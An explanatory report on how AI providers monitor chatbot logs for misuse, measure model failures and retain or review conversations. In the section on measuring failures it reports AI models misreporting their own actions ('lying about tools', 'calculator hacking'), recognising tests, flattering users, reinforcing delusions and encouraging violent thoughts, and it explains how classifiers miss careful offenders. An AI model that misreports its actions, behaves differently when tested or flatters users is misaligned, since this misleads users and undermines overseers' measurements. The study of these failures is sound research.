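Anthropic's investigators look for signs such as a sudden spike in an account's activity, and compare them with normal use. They also check their data against outside reports, and watch social media and hacker forums. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the enforcement team, partners who share intelligence, and public information. A scam centre or a propaganda office rarely uses a single account. Anthropic's *Clio* tool groups conversations by topic, which can reveal coordinated misuse that no individual conversation would.

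OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that grew from social media posts ChatGPT had written. Many of these posts promoted the International Burke Institute, which described itself as an expert community based in Israel. One ChatGPT user was also writing posts for a German-language Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine and the German government. Another had made logos for a dozen Telegram channels, including that one, and kept asking for summaries of their activity in Russian.

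Much of the remaining evidence came from outside the logs. OpenAI reviewed 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. None of the site's articles came from OpenAI's models. The company concluded that the accounts very likely originated in Russia and banned them. It could not work out how the operators were connected to a few real people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute.

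Investigators also have to determine whether the account's owner is the person misusing it. In another of Anthropic's cases, hackers stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The company would have looked like the attacker in logs linked to that key.

At OpenAI, trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, including possible threats of violence. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, some of which the company refers to the police.

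### Warnings, bans and better classifiers

Anthropic can warn a user for a violation or, in severe cases, close the account. It can also restrict a single function. Before Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its tests suggested that spammers would find the tool useful, so the company added a way to switch it off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

To keep banned users from returning, OpenAI may also close their other accounts and try to prevent new ones. It blocked new registrations after banning accounts used by a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* (2026). Some users return anyway, including an influence operation, probably Russian, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). It used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies'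 video models. In such a case, each provider sees only part of the operation's activity, which is one reason providers share information.

Providers then use confirmed cases to improve their systems. Anthropic uses its findings to update classifiers, usage policies and product safeguards. If its detection systems show that Claude has been giving harmful answers, the company can change the system prompt immediately or adjust the reward models for the next round of training. Google (2026) strengthened Gemini and its security controls after finding attackers who used AI to gather information, write phishing messages and develop malware.

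This process is biased because providers can learn only from the cases they find. If a classifier misses a kind of fraud and nobody reports it, the next version's training data will contain no examples of it. The new classifier may then score very well on past cases and still miss the same fraud. Human checks help to some extent. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes regular audits of the classifiers and human decisions on borderline cases.

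### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot, and 1,000 of these are seriously harmful. A quick classifier catches 95% of the harmful conversations and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. It correctly flags 950 conversations but also flags 99,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations are harmful.

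The provider now runs a slower, more careful check on every conversation the quick classifier flagged. This check also catches 95% of the harmful conversations, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 100,000,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the quick classifier | 950 | 99,999 | 100,949 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the careful check | about 900 | about 1,000 | about 1,900 | 47% |

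The careful check makes human review feasible. At five minutes per conversation, one person would need more than four working years to read everything the quick classifier flagged, but only about four weeks to read what remains after the careful check. Someone still needs to read the remaining conversations because more than half are harmless. Assuming one conversation per person, a provider that automatically banned all the remaining users would ban about 1,000 innocent people along with about 900 offenders. It would also miss nearly 100 harmful conversations.

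For a single classifier, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful is

s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the proportion of all conversations that are harmful, s is the proportion of those that the classifier catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. When p is tiny, f matters far more than s. If the quick classifier caught every harmful conversation instead of 95%, the share would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%.

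The result also depends heavily on how common the harm is. If 10,000 of the 100 million conversations were harmful, 90% of those flagged by the same two checks would be harmful. A provider might therefore be able to act on spam almost automatically, but would need far more human review for something as rare as an attempt to build a biological weapon.

The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that the careful check can clear most of the quick classifier's false alarms. These are likely to be the harmless conversations that are hardest to judge, such as a security researcher's questions about malware or a novelist's questions about poison. If the careful check wrongly kept 10% of these false alarms instead of 1%, about 10,900 conversations would remain, and only 8% of them would be harmful.

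### What the 2026 threat reports cover

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish reports on misuse they have disrupted. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers romance scams and covert influence operations, some linked to China. Its June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One group spread comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices.

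OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* followed in October and covered one Russian and one Iranian case. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russian operation set up a fake research centre and recruited people in Latin America to work for it. The recruits apparently did their research in good faith, and much of what the centre published seems to have been their own work rather than ChatGPT's. A classifier that looked only for false or inflammatory text would have found little in those publications.

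Anthropic's September report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and seven types of harm, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. In one case, a Russian-speaking espionage group automated much of its work with AI and targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine. The only case involving the Fable and Mythos models, for which Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule, was an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. The absence of other cases could mean that these models' safeguards work, or that misuse of them is harder to find.

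Google's reports are broader. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. Earlier, in May, Google described the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a software flaw unknown to the maker) that it believes someone developed with AI. Because Google also runs a large security business, some of its findings come from outside Gemini's logs, so a count of its cases would not measure how often people misuse Gemini.

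The reports give less detail about how each case was found. Anthropic credited a combination of classifiers, account-level summaries and Clio for finding an earlier set of cases. OpenAI's account of the Burke Institute campaign starts with the investigation into social media posts, but does not explain what drew the team's attention to them. Providers have a reason to be vague, because details would help the people they are trying to catch. But the vagueness also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether providers needed stored conversations to find the misuse, or whether a tip or a public post would have been enough.

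The cases are also unrepresentative. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. OpenAI's report on the Burke Institute does not include how many accounts OpenAI banned or how many innocent users' conversations investigators read during the investigation.

### Bans, appeals and missing error rates

Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals. The figures for the second half of 2025 come from Anthropic (2026), and those for earlier periods from Anthropic (2025) and an earlier edition of the same page.

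| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

In the latest period, Anthropic overturned about one ban for every 850 it imposed, or 0.12%. The share of bans that were wrong can't be calculated from this, because fewer than 4% of banned users appealed, and an innocent person may find it easier to switch to another chatbot. If 1% of the bans were wrong, Anthropic would have made 14,500 mistakes and corrected about 12% of them. The published totals are consistent with that error rate and with much lower or higher ones.

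Anthropic also doesn't break down the bans by reason. It can ban accounts for breaching its usage policy, its terms of service or its rules on which countries may use Claude. Because a fraudster and someone logging in from an unsupported country each count as one banned account, the total shows little about how much dangerous activity the company found.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret because detection methods can change. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. Its page for the first period mentions only hash-matching for known images, while the page for the second adds classifiers, so at least part of the increase may come from better detection. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the same organisation in the first half of 2026, but OpenAI has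 far more users and different image tools, so the gap does not show that either company is more careful.

The best place to look for error rates may be the reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires. They must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. But the reports cover only services within the Act's scope. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* covers ChatGPT Search, for example, and Anthropic's reports cover certain features of Claude.ai. An error rate for moderating search results would not show how often a provider wrongly bans someone for hacking.

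The number of offenders a provider misses is even harder to find out. The provider could estimate it by having people read a random sample of unflagged conversations, but almost all of these would belong to innocent users. In the example above, the quick classifier misses only 50 harmful conversations among nearly 100 million unflagged ones, so a reviewer would have to read about two million to find one. Sumers and colleagues consider human review of unflagged traffic impractical at this scale and a potential threat to privacy. The provider could instead have testers deliberately misuse the service and count how often they get caught. This would cost less, but it measures only the kinds of misuse that the testers think of.

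### Does monitoring catch the right people?

Critics can object that monitoring mostly catches careless offenders, because skilled criminals know that providers are watching and can take precautions. Meanwhile, ordinary users have their conversations scanned, and some lose their accounts by mistake.

The 2026 cases partially support this objection. One member of the hacking group behind several of Anthropic's cases carelessly exposed a server address and several passwords. But the same report includes suspected state-sponsored groups, whose members are usually professionals. Nobody can calculate the ratio of careless to careful offenders from solved cases, because the most careful offenders would be missing from them.

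With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per conversation, an ordinary user who has 200 harmless conversations has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. If the provider acts only after three flags, the chance that it wrongly acts against this user is about 0.1%. This is a good reason to judge accounts by patterns instead of single messages.

However, the second figure assumes that false alarms are independent, and for some people they won't be. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a recruiter for cybersecurity jobs complains of losing a ChatGPT account after pasting in CVs of people who test companies' defences by attacking them. The recruiter also suspects that no human read the appeal. The post doesn't include OpenAI's explanation, so it doesn't prove that the ban was a mistake. But it illustrates how someone's job could set off the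 same false alarm every working day, and a rule based on repeated flags would then make matters worse.

Providers reply that they design their systems with ordinary users in mind. Anthropic says that avoiding enforcement against harmless content is one of the main engineering challenges for its classifiers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* quotes OpenAI as aiming to stop threats "without disrupting the work of everyday users". OpenAI also argues that even limited use of ChatGPT can expose a much larger operation, as it did with the Burke Institute, where the operators had used the chatbot mainly for promotional posts. This reasonably answers the charge that monitoring catches only minor offenders. To answer the complaint about ordinary users, providers would have to publish how many of their flags and bans turn out to be wrong.

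## How are real conversations used to measure a model's failures?

The logs that providers monitor for misuse by users also contain the model's own mistakes, such as inventing a fact or encouraging a delusion. By studying these logs, providers can find faults they did not expect, estimate how common each one is and forecast how a new model will behave.

### Why tests written in advance miss failures

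Before a release, developers test the new model on prepared prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) points out that these prompts cover only the problems someone has thought of. Many are also deliberately difficult, so a model's failure rate on them is a poor guide to its failure rate in ordinary use.

The improvement measured on a test can differ greatly from the improvement in real conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5 meant to improve its replies to people in distress. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by 89%. OpenAI estimated that failures in such conversations fell by 65% in real traffic.

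Models can also recognise tests and may behave differently when they do. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real conversations. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of tests, and mistook only 5.4% of the real conversations for tests. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

Real conversations can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI judges look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and decide whether ChatGPT was to blame. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave in these conversations as in others. In one, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where it was centred, and ChatGPT kept insisting on the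 details of a different earthquake. In another, a user gave ambiguous instructions for a spreadsheet macro, and ChatGPT's code deleted all their data. The method is less suited to faults that users enjoy, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o episode.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

Suppose OpenAI wants to know how a new model would answer people like Agathe, and her settings allow the company to use her chats. Software removes identifying details from her conversation and keeps the text up to her question about drinking at the wedding. The new model writes its own answer, and a grading model checks it for each fault on a fixed list. The share of sampled conversations with a given fault is the forecast of how often that fault will occur after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI runs the same graders on its real conversations and compares the actual rates with the forecast.

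Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 faults. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their forecasts before looking at the results, although they had improved the method after the model's release. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
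|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is when a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. An automated audit of replayed conversations would have found it before GPT-5.1 came out, but the method later underestimated it in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real service. The team calculates that the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences.

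The replay forecasts were about as accurate overall as assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. They were closer for 11 of the 20 faults, but their average score was no better. They were more useful for faults whose rate changed by at least half, where they were closer for 8 of 11. Across three releases, they also correctly predicted whether disallowed content would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases with a change that large, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's set of difficult prompts. This advantage matters because a provider deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know what will get worse.

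However, the same graders produced both the forecast and the later measurement, so if they consistently overlook a fault, the two rates will agree and both will be too low. A replay of one million conversations will also probably miss a disaster that happens once in 10 million.

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model acts on files or websites, because the new model cannot safely repeat those actions on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code and other aids, a model trying to pick out the real session was right only about half the time. OpenAI has since included forecasts for both ChatGPT and internal use in its safety report on GPT-5.6.

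Anthropic gave new models real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic and graded their replies, according to its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). On relationship questions, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Because Anthropic picked conversations that had already gone wrong, this shows improvement on hard cases but not how often users will encounter sycophancy.

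### How often do conversations go wrong?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. With 800 million weekly users, the user figure of 0.15% would be 1.2 million people. These figures describe the users' condition and do not show that ChatGPT caused it or answered badly.

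OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially. It doesn't give the number of conversations behind them or the error rates of its classifiers. It reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, so this agreement rate cannot confirm the number of distressed users.

Anthropic has published more about its method. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs, adopt the AI's moral judgements in place of their own, or let the AI make personal decisions for them. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, leaving about 110,000. A stronger model then rated the rest for each kind of potential as none, mild,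 moderate or severe.

About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to lead the user to false beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those on software. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average.

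Sharma and colleagues checked the ratings against one person's labels on 50 conversations. The model chose the same level 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Agreement within one level is a weak test, because it allows the model to confuse "moderate" with "severe", and the headline rate counts only "severe". In a separate check, the first filter wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations that the stronger model would have rated moderate or severe for disempowerment or for a risk factor such as vulnerability.

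Anthropic's later study of personal guidance started with 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, which filtering for unique users reduced to about 639,000. In 37,657 of these, people asked what they should do. Anthropic used a classifier to detect sycophancy, with criteria such as whether Claude was willing to push back and whether its praise matched the merit of the user's ideas. As quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These rates are far higher than those in *Who's in Charge?*, partly because the guidance study measured a milder fault and included only conversations in which people asked for guidance.

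Researchers outside the companies have mostly studied people who were already harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 such users. A model labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as delusional, and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. The researchers checked 560 labels by hand and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.57 between the model and the researchers, and 0.61 among the researchers themselves.

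*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm. Of the 102 that its coders judged to involve delusions, 46% included a belief that the AI was conscious. Agreement on the coding, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.44 to 0.80 depending on the question. Both studies show what serious cases look like, but not how common they are, because the participants came forward or others reported them.

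### Correcting a rate for classifier errors

False alarms can distort a published rate as well as leading to wrongful bans. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that a classifier catches, and specificity is 1 minus its false-alarm rate. Correct flags and false alarms add up to the flagged rate:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits to Rogan and Gladen (1978):

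true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier flags 0.25% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.999. The true rate is 0.0015 / 0.899, or about 0.17%, and 40% of the flags are false alarms. Small changes in specificity make a big difference:

| Specificity | True rate if 0.25% are flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28% |
| 0.9995 | 0.22% |
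| 0.999 | 0.17% |
| 0.998 | 0.06% |
| 0.9975 | 0 |

Sharma and colleagues' rate of 0.076% is just as sensitive to errors. If their procedure wrongly rated 1 in 1,300 harmless conversations as severe, false alarms alone could account for the entire rate. Their check on 50 conversations, chosen to include many severe ones, is far too small to rule this out. Missed severe cases would have the opposite effect, so the published rate could be too high or too low.

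The correction works only if the provider knows its classifier's error rates. In 10,000 harmless conversations, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 10 false alarms and a rate of 0.2% about 20, so people have to label thousands of conversations to tell the two rates apart. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the error rates on samples drawn in the same way as the main data. Pinterest applies the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate of violating content.

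The formula also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), and it can't correct the results of a classifier that finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the failures in one company's customer-service-style agents. In one set of conversations it flagged none, and a rate of zero from such a judge is almost no evidence of the true rate.

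### What can outside researchers check?

Outsiders can examine a provider's definitions and any grading instructions it publishes. Sharma and colleagues released theirs, so other researchers can apply the same definitions to other chatbots. But outsiders cannot draw a new sample of Claude or ChatGPT conversations, so they cannot check the published rates.

Public chat collections offer a partial substitute. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection with five OpenAI models and used the resulting failure rates to predict those in real ChatGPT traffic. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to tell a rate of 0.15% from one of 0.07%.

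In Williams and colleagues' related test, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would show a given fault more often, compared with 50% for guessing.

WildChat's conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and about two-thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages, so the sample is poorly suited to finding the long delusional exchanges that Moore and colleagues studied. Predictions were also much worse for faults involving tools and longer tasks. Newer public collections would help, though their volunteers may be just as atypical.

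Researchers can use public data to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. They acknowledge that this judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using a different judge barely changed the ranking, but that judge was also from OpenAI. Because the prompts are public, other researchers can repeat the comparison with their own judge.

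### Which measurements need identifiable records?

OpenAI can replay Agathe's conversation without her name, but it needs her words, and those alone might identify her. In their ChatGPT study, Williams and colleagues also excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and people who had opted out of training. These exclusions protect those users, but the resulting rates may not apply to them. The study may also miss some of the most sensitive questions, since people may well choose a Temporary Chat to ask them.

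Counting people instead of messages requires linking each person's conversations. To estimate the share of weekly users showing signs of suicidal intent, OpenAI had to know which messages came from the same account. A random code that changes every week would be enough for that, but following a person for longer would require a more lasting link. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not see whether someone later returned and regretted following Claude's advice.

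Studying trends can also require old conversations. Sharma and colleagues wanted to compare late 2024 with late 2025, but Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for too short a time, so they used over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. They found that disempowerment potential had become more common, but could not tell whether Claude had changed or different people were giving ratings. A provider could keep monthly totals instead of conversations, but it could not then go back and count a fault it discovered later.

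## Who reads the conversations, and how long are they kept?

A provider can keep a conversation much longer than it stays in the user's chat history. How long depends on the company, the user's settings and whether a classifier or human reviewer has flagged it. Contractors whom providers pay to judge how well their models answer may also read it, even when nobody suspects the user of anything.

### What five providers allow themselves to do

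Christakis compared the policies, help pages and settings of five consumer chatbots as of 23 February 2026. The first table covers training and human review.

| Provider | Trains on chats by default? | How to opt out | Does a rating override the opt-out? | Stated reasons for human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Switch off "Improve the model for everyone" | Yes, for the whole conversation | Improving models, enforcing policies, investigating misuse, support |
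| Google (Gemini) | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Switch off "Keep Activity" | Apparently; Google exempts only users who give no feedback | Running and improving the service, safety, handling feedback |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes, since September 2025 | Switch off "Help Improve Claude" | Unclear; Anthropic keeps feedback data for up to 5 years | Preventing abuse, investigating incidents, improving Claude if settings or feedback allow |
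| xAI (Grok) | Yes | Separate privacy settings on X and grok.com | Yes, for the whole conversation | Improving models, investigating misuse, legal duties |
| DeepSeek | Policy allows training; default unclear | Policy offers an opt-out but no clear path to it | — | Security and operations |

The second table shows how long each company keeps different kinds of chat. The periods for ordinary, deleted and temporary ChatGPT chats come from newer help pages, including OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The rest come from Christakis. In both tables, a dash means Christakis lists nothing specific.

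| Provider | Ordinary chats | Deleted chats | Temporary chats | Chats read by reviewers | Flagged chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 30 days | No separate period disclosed | Longer if security requires it |
| Google | In the user's history while "Keep Activity" is on; otherwise up to 72 hours | — | — | Up to 3 years | — |
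| Anthropic | 30 days, or up to 5 years if the user allows training | Up to 30 days | — | — | Up to 2 years; scores up to 7 years |
| xAI | — | About 30 days | About 30 days, with exceptions | No separate period disclosed | — |
| DeepSeek | — | — | — | No clear period | — |

Anthropic's retention periods for ordinary chats apply to copies in its back-end systems and do not limit how long a chat stays available to the user in the app.

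Christakis also cites *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King et al., 2025), which examined the privacy policies of six American developers, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. All six trained on consumer chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. The developers typically excluded business customers' chats from training unless those customers opted in. King and colleagues criticised OpenAI's label "Improve the model for everyone" as an attempt to make people feel guilty about refusing.

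Both studies compare published documents, so they show what the companies permit themselves to do, but not how often staff open a conversation or whether deletion works as described.

### Settings that control more than one thing

Clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down at OpenAI or xAI overrides the user's opt-out, so reporting a bad answer means giving up some privacy. xAI explains this on a help page but not beside the opt-out switch. A provider needs some of the conversation to understand a thumbs-down, but it could ask for permission when the user clicks. Christakis wants providers to end the override, or at least to show a notice that users cannot miss.

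Since January 2026, X's terms of service have counted prompts and outputs from Grok on X as user content, which X may use "for any purpose", including training. Christakis thinks this licence undercuts the opt-out in the privacy settings.

Google uses one Gemini setting, "Keep Activity", to control both chat history and training. Users who turn it off stop Google from training on their future chats, unless they give feedback, but they can no longer return to those chats. Outside the European Economic Area and the UK, they also lose features that rely on saved chats, such as personalisation. Someone who uses Gemini for a long project therefore has a practical reason to leave training on. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users opt out of training and keep their full history.

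At Anthropic, a user's choice about training also determines how long the company keeps their chats. Until September 2025, the company did not train on consumer chats unless users submitted feedback. It then turned training on by default and, for users who left it on, extended back-end retention from 30 days to as much as five years. It made the choice fairly visible by showing it to existing users when they accepted the new terms and to new users when they signed up. If a user reopens an old conversation, the current setting applies to it, which users may not expect.

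Even if a user opts out, Anthropic may still use conversations flagged by its safety classifiers to train safety models, enforce its rules or do safety research. It keeps the flagged text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Anthropic uses old scores to check, for example, whether a classifier has started to flag conversations more often. A score reveals less than the conversation does, but one indicating that someone's chat looked suicidal is still sensitive years later.

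When a harm is rare, most flagged conversations are harmless, so a provider that kept everything a quick classifier flagged would mostly be storing the conversations of innocent people. That makes these long retention periods harder to defend. As Christakis describes them, Anthropic's retention periods do not depend on whether a person has confirmed the flag.

### What deletion removes

If Agathe deletes her conversation about the wedding, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, except for any copy it has already de-identified or must keep for security or legal reasons. OpenAI deletes any audio or video clips from a voice chat along with the conversation. It follows the same schedule when someone deletes an account.

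OpenAI may keep a copy of a ChatGPT Temporary Chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. According to OpenAI, the chat can still use facts from ChatGPT's memory if the user chooses to personalise it. If the user saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one. It then stays in the account until the user deletes it, and OpenAI may train on it if the user's settings allow.

If a user who agreed to training deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes the stored copy within 30 days instead of keeping it for five years. Flagged conversations are an exception and can be kept longer. Deletion cannot remove what a model has already learned from a conversation, and switching off training may not affect a training run that has already begun.

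Google makes an exception for Gemini chats that a human reviewer has seen. Christakis found that it keeps these chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes all their Gemini activity. It also keeps related information such as the user's language, device type and location. Google disconnects the chat from the user's account before review, which makes it harder for the reviewer to identify the person but also means the user can't delete the copy. OpenAI's exception for de-identified chats likewise protects the user's identity but leaves them unable to delete the text.

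### Who can read a chat

Providers show conversations to people for two main reasons. Safety staff read flagged conversations to decide whether someone is misusing the service or is in danger. Other reviewers read conversations to assess the model's answers, and ordinary chats can be as useful for this as alarming ones. Opting out of training may therefore keep a conversation from these reviewers, but safety staff may still read it if it is flagged.

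Access can extend beyond these reviewers. Christakis cites an analysis by NordVPN, a company that sells privacy software, which lists six kinds of people or systems that might have access to ChatGPT conversations. These include outside contractors, administrators of business accounts, Microsoft as a supplier of computing infrastructure, and police with a valid legal order.

Of the five providers, only Google bluntly warns users not to enter confidential information or anything they would not want a reviewer to see. The others mention human review mainly in policies and help pages. Users cannot find out from any of these disclosures whether anyone has read a particular chat. Christakis proposes that providers notify users, where feasible, when a conversation goes to a reviewer, or at least give them a log of the kinds of access that have occurred. A notice could tip off someone under investigation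 for fraud, but that concern hardly applies when a reviewer is only grading ChatGPT's answer.

### Project Lily

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media described this second kind of review in detail. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked internal documents and real prompts to report that OpenAI had hundreds of contractors reading ChatGPT conversations and rating and criticising the replies. The contractors could be shown whole conversations, some containing sensitive personal information.

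The contractors did not see usernames, but above the prompt they could see a summary of what ChatGPT remembered about the user. Constantin (2026) writes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that this summary sometimes showed what the person had previously used the chatbot for and where they might live. OpenAI first ran the text through a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information. OpenAI warns in its documentation that this model can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. The company also acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details could get through.

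If Agathe's conversation reached a contractor, the filter could not remove mention of the antidepressant, because the contractor would need it to judge whether the advice on alcohol was safe. The contractor could also learn from the memory summary that she lives in Lyon and has been asking about divorce law.

The project also has a safety purpose. The documents Cox saw show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human-like. Contractors can help with this because, unlike users rating answers that flatter them, they have no personal stake in the praise. The memory summary may also help, because a model can become more agreeable when it has more information about a user, and a reviewer who sees only the last message might miss that. These benefits are a reason for some human review, but they do not show that OpenAI needs hundreds of people to read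 real conversations, or that chats from volunteers would be inadequate.

Most users are unlikely to have a conversation read on any given day. If 500 contractors each read 100 conversations a day, 250 days a year, they would read 12.5 million a year. With about 900 million users, and no more than one conversation read from each, a user's chance of having a conversation read would be about 0.006% on a working day and 1.4% over a year. The true figures depend on workloads and sampling methods that OpenAI has not published.

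404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. According to Constantin, the company did not answer until after the article came out, when it pointed to a help page. Christakis had already found human review described in OpenAI's policies and help pages in February. But someone who works with the prompts told Cox they doubted users would imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. The project has since led to a lawsuit.

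Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. It said it does this for users who have the relevant setting switched on, and that it removes account identifiers first.

### Meta's contractors in 2025

Reviewers for Meta described weaker protection a year earlier. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, summarises Business Insider's interviews with four contract workers who found the work through Alignerr and Outlier, platforms that recruit people to help train AI. The workers said they saw real names, phone numbers and email addresses in conversations with Meta's chatbots. Some users treated the chatbot as a friend or romantic partner and sent it selfies and explicit photos.

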